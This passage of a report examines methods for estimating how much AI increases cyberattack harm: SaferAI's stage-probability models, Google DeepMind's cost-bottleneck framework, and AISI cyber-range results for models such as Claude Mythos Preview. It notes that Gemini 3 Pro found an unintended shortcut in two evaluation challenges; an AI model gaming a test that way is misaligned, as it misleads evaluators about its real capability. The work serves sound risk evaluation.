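As a check, the team scaled up the ransoms in the model to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is some evidence that the product is about the right size. It is much weaker evidence for the individual stages, because an overestimate at one stage can cancel an underestimate at another. Such errors can distort estimates of AI uplift. If lateral movement really succeeds 95% of the time, AI can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, whereas the model's 65% would allow an increase of up to 35.

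### From benchmark tasks to stage probabilities

To estimate the same quantities for AI-assisted attacks, the team linked each one to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked a security expert to check a subset.

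The experts then answered questions of this form: if an AI model can solve every task up to this one, how likely is this attacker to complete this stage against this victim? Their answers link each task to stage probabilities. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and look up the corresponding probabilities without consulting the experts again.

The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of expert elicitation. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then met online to discuss their disagreements before giving final estimates individually. The ransomware model has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each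 expert gave 50 sets of estimates in each round. To limit the number of questions, the team left out stages with a baseline of 85% or more, which were discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration.

Some of the links between benchmark and stage are weak. The team uses Cybench for lateral movement because a few of its tasks involve several servers. It also uses Cybench for the chance that the victim pays, reasoning that the benchmark tests cryptography and that good encryption might strengthen the attackers' position. The team says that neither benchmark is ideal for this, and many of the experts found it hard to infer the outcome of a ransom negotiation from performance on a coding task. They also disagreed about the number of attackers. Some pointed out that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit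 of one bitcoin.

Placing a real AI model on the scale is also imprecise, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from an OpenAI agent that had found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of them.

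The nine experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, and for comparison on this one, the team simulated experts by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in the roles of five security specialists. One human expert then reviewed the answers for implausible values.

### Combining uncertain estimates by simulation

Multiplying best guesses, as in the $102 million calculation, gives a misleading total when the uncertainty is lopsided. If the most likely number of attackers is 10, but the number could be anywhere from 0 to 60, the average is higher than 10. For quantities like this the team uses the PERT distribution, whose average is

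(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives (0 + 40 + 60) / 6, or about 17. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. In both cases it fits the curve to each expert's best guess and range.

The Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual harm. The team did this 100,000 times for the simulated experts. An analyst can use the resulting distribution to find the average annual harm and the probability that it exceeds, say, $1 billion.

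This spread describes the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year or how bad the worst single attack could be. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately, because experts are unlikely to allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate an average.

### What "the previous stage succeeded" means

The product rule conditions each stage's probability on all the earlier stages. Murray and colleagues asked experts to condition only on the previous tactic, which is a simpler question. They argue that the two are equivalent because failure at any tactic makes the whole attack fail.

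That is right if the expert takes "the previous tactic succeeded" to mean that the attacker has got through every tactic up to that point, because the condition then includes the earlier successes, so the simpler question has the same answer as the full one. If the expert takes it to mean only that this one tactic succeeded, the answer can be wrong.

Suppose that 100 intruders are already inside similar networks, and that an attack requires privilege escalation, discovery and collection. Fifty of them gain administrator rights. Discovery doesn't depend on those rights, so 40 of these 50 map their networks, as do 40 of the other 50. Collection is much easier with administrator rights. Among the intruders who mapped their networks, it succeeds for 36 of the 40 who have those rights, but only 4 of the 40 who don't.

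Thirty-six of the 100 attacks therefore succeed. The product rule gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%. But an expert who considers everyone who completed discovery, with or without administrator rights, will put collection's success rate at 40 out of 80, or 50%. The product is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%. The argument's conclusion therefore fails in this example even though its premise, that every tactic is necessary, is true.

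The loose reading is tempting because ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order and an intruder can succeed at one without completing those listed before it. The SaferAI team seems to have used the stricter reading when it set the baseline. Its reasoning for collection assumes that the attacker already has administrator rights, which come from privilege escalation, three places earlier in the list. It would be safest to tell experts explicitly to assume that the attacker has completed every earlier stage.

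### The error from multiplying averages

Analysts make a related error when they multiply average success rates from separate tests. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of five stages with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and complete each with probability 0.1. A skilled attacker completes the whole attack 59% of the time (0.9^5) and an unskilled one almost never does, so 29.5% of all attempts succeed. The average success rate at each stage, measured on all attackers, is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives 3.1%.

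The product rule is valid, but an analyst who uses 0.5 for every stage is in effect assuming that a fresh mix of attackers attempts each one. Half of the attackers complete the first stage, and nine out of ten of those are skilled, so the success rate at the second stage is 0.82 among the attackers who reach it. By the last stage it is almost 0.9.

The error can be even more misleading in estimates of uplift. Suppose AI raises unskilled attackers' probability of success at every stage from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves skilled attackers' probability unchanged.

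| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated for each group, then averaged | 29.5% | 31.1% | 1.05 |
| Averages multiplied | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |

AI has greatly increased the unskilled attackers' success rate at each stage, but they still complete all five stages only 3% of the time, so the overall success rate barely rises. Multiplying the average success rates for each stage would wrongly suggest a fivefold increase. Anyone who combines published results risks this error, because most studies report a stage's average success rate across all participants or test machines.

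Differences between victims have the same effect. A company with good monitoring is harder to attack at several stages, so the intrusions that reach the later stages are mostly at companies with poor monitoring.

The SaferAI models avoid part of this problem. Each model covers one type of attacker and one type of victim, which narrows the mix, and the experts estimate conditional probabilities, at least in principle. The simulation also takes all the values in each draw from the same expert. If one expert thought every stage succeeded 90% of the time and another thought 10%, mixing their answers stage by stage would produce the same error as mixing skilled and unskilled attackers. Murray and colleagues add that conditioning every stage on a benchmark score captures some of the links between stages. But this accounts only for differences in AI capability. The attackers within a scenario still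 differ, and several experts pointed out that AI might help weaker groups much more than stronger ones.

### What the nine models found

With the AI of late 2025, estimated annual harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, which the simulated experts attributed to personalised emails and faster research on victims. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and that none of the four quantities in the formula was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The estimates were higher still for an AI model that solves every task in both benchmarks.

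The two exceptions, where estimated harm fell, were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. In both, the simulated experts suggested that AI tools might get in an expert attacker's way. The team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. The apparent reduction in harm may therefore be partly an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty.

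For the small-company ransomware model, the simulated experts' most likely values with late-2025 AI were 66% for initial access, 61% for execution, 76% for privilege escalation and 70% for lateral movement, only slightly above the baseline. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty, as the range for initial access was 18% to 93%.

Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, with the simulated answers within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times larger. Most of this gap comes from quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated answers were up to 70% lower. If two such quantities are both 70% lower, multiplying them makes the total about 11 times smaller. The human and simulated estimates therefore differ most on how many attacks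 there will be and how much damage each will do, which stage-by-stage tests don't measure.

The human estimates have problems too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. The nine experts also differed in whether they widened their ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's.

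Murray and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations and warn readers not to base decisions on them without further validation. They say comparisons, such as which risks to address first, are a better use. The comparisons also need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, who disagreed sharply with people in the only scenario where the team could check. The "late 2025" level is out of date, since it relies on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Cybench and an older OpenAI agent for BountyBench, and AISI's tests have recorded large improvements since then.

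### Simplifications and a rival method

These models treat each stage as either a success or a failure. If a ransomware group steals a company's data but fails to lock its files, the formula counts the attack as a failure that caused no harm. The group can still threaten to publish the data, however, and Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware gang Cl0p increasingly does this. The models also can't represent an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that make later detection more likely.

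The models also hold defences constant and assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, with no effective safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The team could account for safeguards by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Defences are harder to include because companies that suffer more attacks spend more on security, and attackers may make more attempts once a method proves profitable. The formula treats its four quantities as independent, but these responses make them depend on one another.

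In 2026, members of the SaferAI team said the main limitation of their approach was probably its reliance on just two benchmarks. They also said some experts had seen little connection between a task and the stage they had to estimate. The team is working on adding cyber ranges, AI agent transcripts and records of real incidents.

A more radical alternative skips the stages and asks experts directly how much damage a given AI model will cause. Experts could then allow for better defences, growing numbers of attacks and anything else they consider important. The SaferAI team prefers narrow questions because experts find them easier, and because people who answer a broad question may be picturing different attacks. It concedes that multiplying the narrow answers may lose whatever accuracy they gain, and it hasn't yet compared the two methods. Direct estimates would also give little indication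 of which stage AI had made easier. But if experts agree about each stage and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula. A single published figure would hide that disagreement, while asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would at least reveal it.

### Berkeley's Bayesian-network proposal

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) ask at what point an AI model's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable. AI companies have published thresholds of this kind, but most describe what a model can do and give no figure for the resulting risk. Google's, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The University of California, Berkeley group wants quantitative thresholds, so that a company can tell when it is getting close to one. It proposes estimating the risk with Bayesian networks,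 using benchmarks, tests by human attackers and other evidence, and updating the estimate as more evidence arrives.

The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but very simple ones. Benchmark scores feed into the stage probabilities, which are multiplied to give a total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't be used to calculate other probabilities, such as that of lateral movement given successful exfiltration. A fuller network could be used for this, and could also include a variable for the attacker's skill that affects every stage, which would prevent the averaging error. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, such a network would give the correct 29.5%. Given that an attacker had completed the first stage, it would raise the probability that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 90%.

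A fuller network requires experts to estimate more numbers. With two levels of skill, they must give two probabilities for each stage. If every quantity in the ransomware model depended on both benchmarks, each with five levels, an expert would have to give 250 sets of estimates per round (25 combinations for each of the ten quantities) instead of 50. Murray and colleagues give this increase as a reason for using one benchmark per quantity.

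Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method by breaking phishing down into measurable variables, without proposing a single definitive threshold. Phishing is a sensible place to start because companies can count messages, clicks and losses, which would give the model real data to update on. But it is only one way into a computer network. Extending the method to a complete intrusion would require estimating how likely an attacker with AI is to complete each of the later stages. SaferAI put that question to its nine experts, and there is still little real-world data to answer it.

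## Adding up costs and finding bottlenecks

Attackers can often recover from a failed stage by spending more on it, so the failure makes the attack more expensive without ending it. For example, a criminal group whose exploit doesn't work can pay a programmer for another week. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring AI's effect through such costs. They estimate what each stage costs without AI, then test how much of the expensive work a model can take over. Their method adds costs across an attack, whereas SaferAI's models multiply probabilities, and the two methods can give different answers about which stage matters most.

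### Google DeepMind's framework

Statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing a basket of goods. Similarly, Rodriguez and colleagues want to repeatedly price a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI improves.

To choose the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's security company Mandiant and other sources. The data on AI use come from known hacking groups' activity on Google's Gemini and exclude groups that used other companies' models or that Google didn't recognise. Many of the examples are mundane, such as reading about published software flaws or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

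The basket has seven types of attack:

- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit.

The team chose attacks that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, the average saving for these attacks probably overstates the saving across all attacks. The attack types also overlap, since a ransomware gang may get in by phishing.

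The team then looked for bottlenecks by using Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks to list the hardest parts of each attack type. For a zero-day attack, these include finding an unknown flaw and using it before the software's maker can fix it.

The team also surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. A second expert then reviewed or commented on the estimates. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounts for at least 10% of the total cost.

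| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

Weaponization has the largest average share of an attack's cost, but actions on objectives have by far the highest average cost in dollars. SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, accounts for the difference because it was expensive enough to dominate the dollar average, whereas every attack counts equally in the average of shares. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

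The experts estimated the cost of repeating a known success from a detailed description, so their estimates probably leave out the cost of many of the original attackers' dead ends. All ten experts also work for the same company, and no more than two of them looked at any one attack.

After finding the bottlenecks, the team selected 50 capture-the-flag tasks that test the skills involved. The tasks came from an unpublished collection by Pattern Labs (now Irregular), so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.

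The last step in the framework is a "cost differential score" for how much a model could reduce attackers' costs. The paper suggests basing the score on measures such as time saved and expertise required, but it reports only success rates and gives no numerical scores. It uses a heat map, shaded to show the potential saving at each stage of each type of attack. The heat map has no row for cross-site scripting, and the paper gives no formula for turning success rates into shades.

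### From 11 of 50 challenges to 11 of the 12 hardest

The original test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did best on operational security because those tasks depend less on long sequences of exact commands. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

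A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean a large saving. The paper links operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, which together take less than 10% of the average attack's working days. Even if AI did all the work in both stages, the average saving would be under 10%. Staying hidden mainly helps by letting the attack continue, and a sum of working days doesn't include that benefit.

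Later models did far better. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the Gemini 2.5 models scored 6 out of 12 on the hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro scored 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly.

Google warns against strictly comparing the models, because newer ones had more tools and often more attempts. It counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 10 to 30 attempts and Gemini 3 Pro 75. Extra attempts make a rare success more likely, but they don't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 attempts.

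Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that each simulate a complete attack, and it solved none. So a model can do almost every bottleneck task separately and still fail to link them. Adding up the savings at each stage assumes that linking the stages takes no extra work, or that a person does it.

Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports the same result for the next, somewhat stronger model. This may not hold for Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google, in its safety summary, can't rule out that the model has reached various thresholds.

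Google says it aims to estimate how much a model would reduce the average cost of a high-impact attack. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives the number of challenges solved and a verdict, but no figure for that reduction, so outsiders can't check how Google got from the challenge results to the verdict.

### What a cheaper stage is worth

Suppose an attack costs 100 units, half of it for developing an exploit, and AI cuts the cost of that stage by 90%.

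| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Share of total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 20 | 36% |
| Exploit development | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| Data theft | 20 | 20 | 36% |
| Whole attack | 100 | 55 | 100% |

The whole attack now costs 55 units, a saving of 45%. Even if AI removed the cost of exploit development completely, the attack would still cost 50 units, so a better exploit-writing model could save the attacker at most another 5.

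The percentage saved on a whole attack is each stage's share of the cost multiplied by the percentage reduction at that stage, summed over the stages. In Google's survey, weaponization averages 36% of the cost, so making it free would save 36% on average. Making a stage free would save at most 10% if that stage only just met Google's definition of a bottleneck.

The bottleneck also moves. In the example, exploit development falls from 50% of the cost to 9%, below Google's cut-off, and reconnaissance and data theft become the largest expenses. An evaluator who kept testing exploit development would record further progress that hardly affected the attacker's budget. Rodriguez and colleagues call for regular updates to the bottleneck analysis, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists such analysis among the projects needed to build a basic evidence base.

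A 90% reduction may be modest for some tasks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026) claims that its researchers used a model to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, a task that usually takes months. This is a company's account of one success, and it doesn't mention how many searches found nothing.

The total should also include the cost of running the AI. When Google DeepMind accounted for this cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro did "considerably worse" in its slower Deep Think mode than without it.

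In the product model, doubling the success rate of any stage that succeeds at most half the time doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, whatever the stage costs. In the cost example, by contrast, halving the cost of exploit development saves 25 units, while halving the cost of delivery saves 5. A bottleneck in the cost model is a stage that takes much of the budget, while in the product model it is a stage that often fails.

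How much a lower cost per attack increases harm depends on how attackers respond. With a fixed budget, an attacker who pays 55 units per attack instead of 100 could make 1.8 times as many attacks. But a gang that already has more targets than it can handle might keep the savings. Cheaper attacks might also attract new gangs.

### Whether the attacker can try again

The choice between the two methods depends largely on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each try at a stage costs 10 units and succeeds half the time. AI then makes one stage certain to succeed.

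| | Without AI | First stage certain | Last stage certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a success, if the attacker can retry only the failed stage | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Average cost of a success, if any failure means starting again | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| Chance of success, if the attacker has one attempt | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

In the first row, each uncertain stage takes two tries on average, so it costs 20 units. Because the total is the sum of the stages' costs, doubling one stage's success rate saves only a sixth of it.

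If any failure means starting again, improving the last stage halves the cost because it prevents failures that happen after the attacker has paid for all the earlier stages. Improving the first stage saves less because more attempts then reach later stages and fail there. Looking only at the cost of each stage would miss this difference.

With only one attempt, the attacker's budget is irrelevant once the attack begins, and the product model gives the right answer.

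Cost models therefore suit attackers who can pay, wait and retry, such as a state agency with years to prepare or a gang with thousands of possible victims, while probabilities suit an attacker who needs one particular victim and may get only one chance. Many attacks involve both situations, because an attacker can test an exploit privately as often as the budget allows, but a mistake inside the victim's network may set off an alarm. For these attacks, an analyst could use costs for preparation and probabilities for the stages after first contact. The SaferAI models already treat preparation separately.

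Retries may also help explain a discrepancy in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Multiplying the stage probabilities for one type of attack gives an 8.4% chance of completing it, but evidence from a simulated network suggests 60% for a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. If the stage probabilities describe single tries, an agent that can repeat failed steps should succeed much more often than their product suggests. The simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real company's.

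### Stages that money does not solve

Google's survey estimates the cost of each stage when a competent specialist does it. A specialist might need 20 days to write an exploit that a novice might never manage to write. If AI enables the novice to write it, a model based on the specialist's time records a saving of at most 20 days' pay, but the more important change is that another person can now attack.

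The novice could instead hire someone, which would give the missing skill a price. Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) tried pricing a whole attack this way in *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs*. In their method, which influenced Google's survey, an analyst lists everything an attacker needs at each Lockheed Martin stage, such as skills, equipment, software or a bribed employee. The analyst then lists alternative ways to get each item, with a price range for each. The attacker needs every item but only one way of getting it, so adding up the cheapest alternatives gives the minimum cost of the attack, and adding up the most expensive gives the maximum.

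The researchers' example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system, which has no internet connection. To study the system, the attacker can buy the hardware for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a cheaper software version. Delivering the attack costs much more than it would over the internet, because someone has to reach the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. The prices are the researchers' estimates, but the example shows that a cost model can include a physical barrier if attackers can pay to get past it.

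Haga and colleagues found, however, that comparing an attack's total cost with an attacker's assumed wealth wasn't very useful for identifying likely attackers. Their software therefore also excludes attackers who lack the necessary time, technical skill or access, or who are unwilling to break the law. For example, its "terrorist" profile has plenty of money but minimal technical skill, so the software rules it out for any attack that requires more skill.

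These rules work like probabilities of 0 or 1 in a product, because one unmet requirement stops the attack, however much the attacker saves elsewhere. A cost model can therefore describe a stage that money alone can't get an attacker through, but only by adding conditions that aren't costs. These conditions are cruder than probabilities, since they treat an attacker as either having enough skill or not. Haga and colleagues recommend the method for specific attacks with few alternatives. Seven of the eight security professionals who tried an early version had trouble telling a required resource from a way of getting it.

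AI may remove some of these conditions but not others. In the ship example, AI might provide the technical skill to alter the charts, but the attacker would still need someone on board. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators report both the bottleneck a model weakens and the human and physical constraints that remain.

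## Testing whole intrusions in simulated networks and real campaigns

Multiplying the success probabilities of the stages underestimates an agent's chance of completing an attack if it can retry failed steps or find another route, and overestimates it if linking the stages is difficult. Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved hard single tasks but no complete attack, pointed to the second problem. Stage results alone don't show which error is larger. To find out, evaluators have to let an agent attempt the whole attack many times and measure how often it reaches the goal.

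A cyber range lets evaluators test a whole intrusion in a simulated network. The agent gets a starting point and a goal, and software records each step it completes. The agent starts each stage with whatever it has achieved so far, including any passwords it found and notes it kept, whereas a single-stage test starts from a state the evaluator prepared. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved to building its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

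Short tasks can also make a model look closer to its rivals than it is. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but AISI found that on the longer ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is three months older.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The agent has to find its way through the network, collect credentials, move between machines and finally steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It allows each run up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit it uses for its time-horizon estimates.

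In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. By May, AISI had tested a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in the first results, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises, and 3 of 10 in AISI's May post.

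With only ten runs, chance can strongly affect the results. Three successes in ten give a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the completion rate. Even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least this much nearly one time in five.

Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the improvement is real. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

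The first version got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An agent that never reaches a stage provides no data on how well it would do there. To estimate the conditional success probability of a late stage, evaluators need either an agent that reaches it or a test that starts there.

### What 3 completions in 10 imply about each step

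Suppose that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally difficult and independent, and that a run ends at the first step the agent can't get past. If *p* is the chance of getting past one step, a 30% completion rate implies

*p*^32 = 0.30, so *p* = 0.30^(1/32) = 0.963

An agent therefore needs to get past each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its runs. The agent can retry a step within a run, so this figure isn't the success rate of a single try. It also depends on how many steps the designers divided the attack into. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, and an agent would need to get past each milestone 87% of the time to finish 30% of its runs.

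The assumption of equal steps also predicts how far the average run should get:

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*^32 = *p*(1 − *p*^32) / (1 − *p*) ≈ 18 steps

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged almost 18. If the steps were equally difficult, failed runs would average only about 12, because many would end early.

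The same calculation can predict the completion rate from the average number of steps. The average for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart that The Decoder reproduced.

| Model | Average steps completed | Completion rate if all steps were equal | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | about 22 | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |

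If every step were equally difficult, about 11 of these 30 runs should have finished, but only five did. On average, all three models got further before failing than their completion rates would suggest.

One explanation is that one step late in the chain is much harder than the rest. For example, suppose the agent gets past step 21 only 41% of the time, but past each of the other 31 steps 99% of the time. It would then finish 30% of its runs and average about 22 steps, which matches both of Mythos Preview's results.

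Under this alternative, if the next model could always get past step 21 but were otherwise no better, it would finish 73% of its runs. If all the steps were equally difficult, removing one would raise the completion rate only from 30% to 31%. An evaluator who assumed a 96.3% success rate at every step would miss the bottleneck.

The token limit could produce a similar pattern. If an agent uses its tokens at a fairly steady rate, many runs will stop at about the same point and look as if they failed at a difficult step. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expects it would get further with more. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would need to know where each run stopped and whether it had tokens left.

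The pattern could also be partly luck. If all steps were equally hard and three of ten runs finished, the other seven would do at least as well as Mythos Preview's other seven about 6% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figure is about 1% or less, though it relies on an average read off a chart. This is fairly good evidence that the steps aren't equally hard, but it doesn't show which ones are hard.

### Stage-by-stage estimates against measured success

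*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared a product of stage probabilities with the measured success rate. It tested the "milestone method", which Phuong and colleagues proposed earlier that year for tasks that an agent rarely completes. The evaluator divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task.

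The method needs fewer runs to reach a given precision. Suppose a task has three milestones and an agent passes each 20% of the time, so it completes the task 0.8% of the time. In 300 complete runs, the evaluator would expect two or three successes and might see none. Running 100 attempts at each milestone instead would give about 20 successes at each. The typical error in the estimate for the whole task would fall from about 64% of the true value to about 35%.

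Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks for their comparison, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems. They gave most of the tasks to GPT-4o and some easier ones to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each task 100 times from beginning to end and 100 times from each milestone. The runs from each milestone started from the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier milestones.

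They then scored the complete runs under two rules. Under the first, a run succeeded only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in the set order, as the method assumes. The milestone estimates were accurate under this rule, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the method consistently underestimated success, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

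The underestimate came from runs that reached the right answer by another route. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect a larger bias in complex real-world work. An intruder who can't get a password from one machine may find a different one on another machine, and a fixed list of milestones would count this as a failure.

None of the tasks was a cyberattack, and the AI models tested are now old. But the cause of the bias doesn't depend on the AI model, and it applies to intrusions because ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order. The bias may also help explain why the range-based estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was so much higher than the product of the stage probabilities. SaferAI's risk models are less prone to it than a strict list of milestones because their stages are broader. They would still underestimate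 success if attackers could succeed without a tactic modelled as essential.

Prepared starting points can also cause the opposite error. If a human expert writes them, the agent may start each milestone with better information than it would have collected itself. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by taking the starting points from the agent's own attempts, which is possible only if the agent sometimes passes every milestone.

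They also tested a second method from Phuong and colleagues for tasks that the agent never completes. A human expert chooses the most promising of several possible next actions, and the evaluator at least halves the estimated success rate after each choice to allow for the help, even if almost any action would have worked. After ten easy choices, the estimate can't be higher than about 1 in 1,000. The method underestimated success on every task.

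Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what evaluators can conclude if an agent fails every milestone test. The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases. Suppose there are *k* milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability *p*, and it has *B* attempts in total, where each try at a milestone counts as one. Its chance of completing the task is approximately

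- *Bp*^*k* if every failure sends it back to the beginning;
- (*Bp*)^*k* / *k*! if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

If an agent has 20 attempts in total and a 1% chance of success at each of three milestones, exact calculation puts its chance of completing the task at about 1 in 56,000 if each failure erases all its progress, and about 1 in 1,000 if it keeps its progress. In the paper's own example, an agent fails ten tests at each of four milestones. An evaluator who wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task can allow it at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

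Intrusions usually fall between these cases. An intruder who fails to copy a database may still have a password obtained the day before, but will lose everything if the company notices and resets its accounts. The same failed tests therefore support a much weaker safety claim for an unmonitored network than for a monitored one.

These guarantees also require that the task has no alternative route and that the agent does no better in a real attack than in the tests. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that tasks often do have alternative routes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that milestone tests can't check whether an agent would do better in a real attack.

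### Separate tests for getting in and moving on

The first AISI ranges start after the attacker has entered the network, so their completion rates leave out the entry stage. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests entry and later stages separately. Its first track has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, a kind of software intruders often use to get in. Its second track has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts from an entry point and tries to spread.

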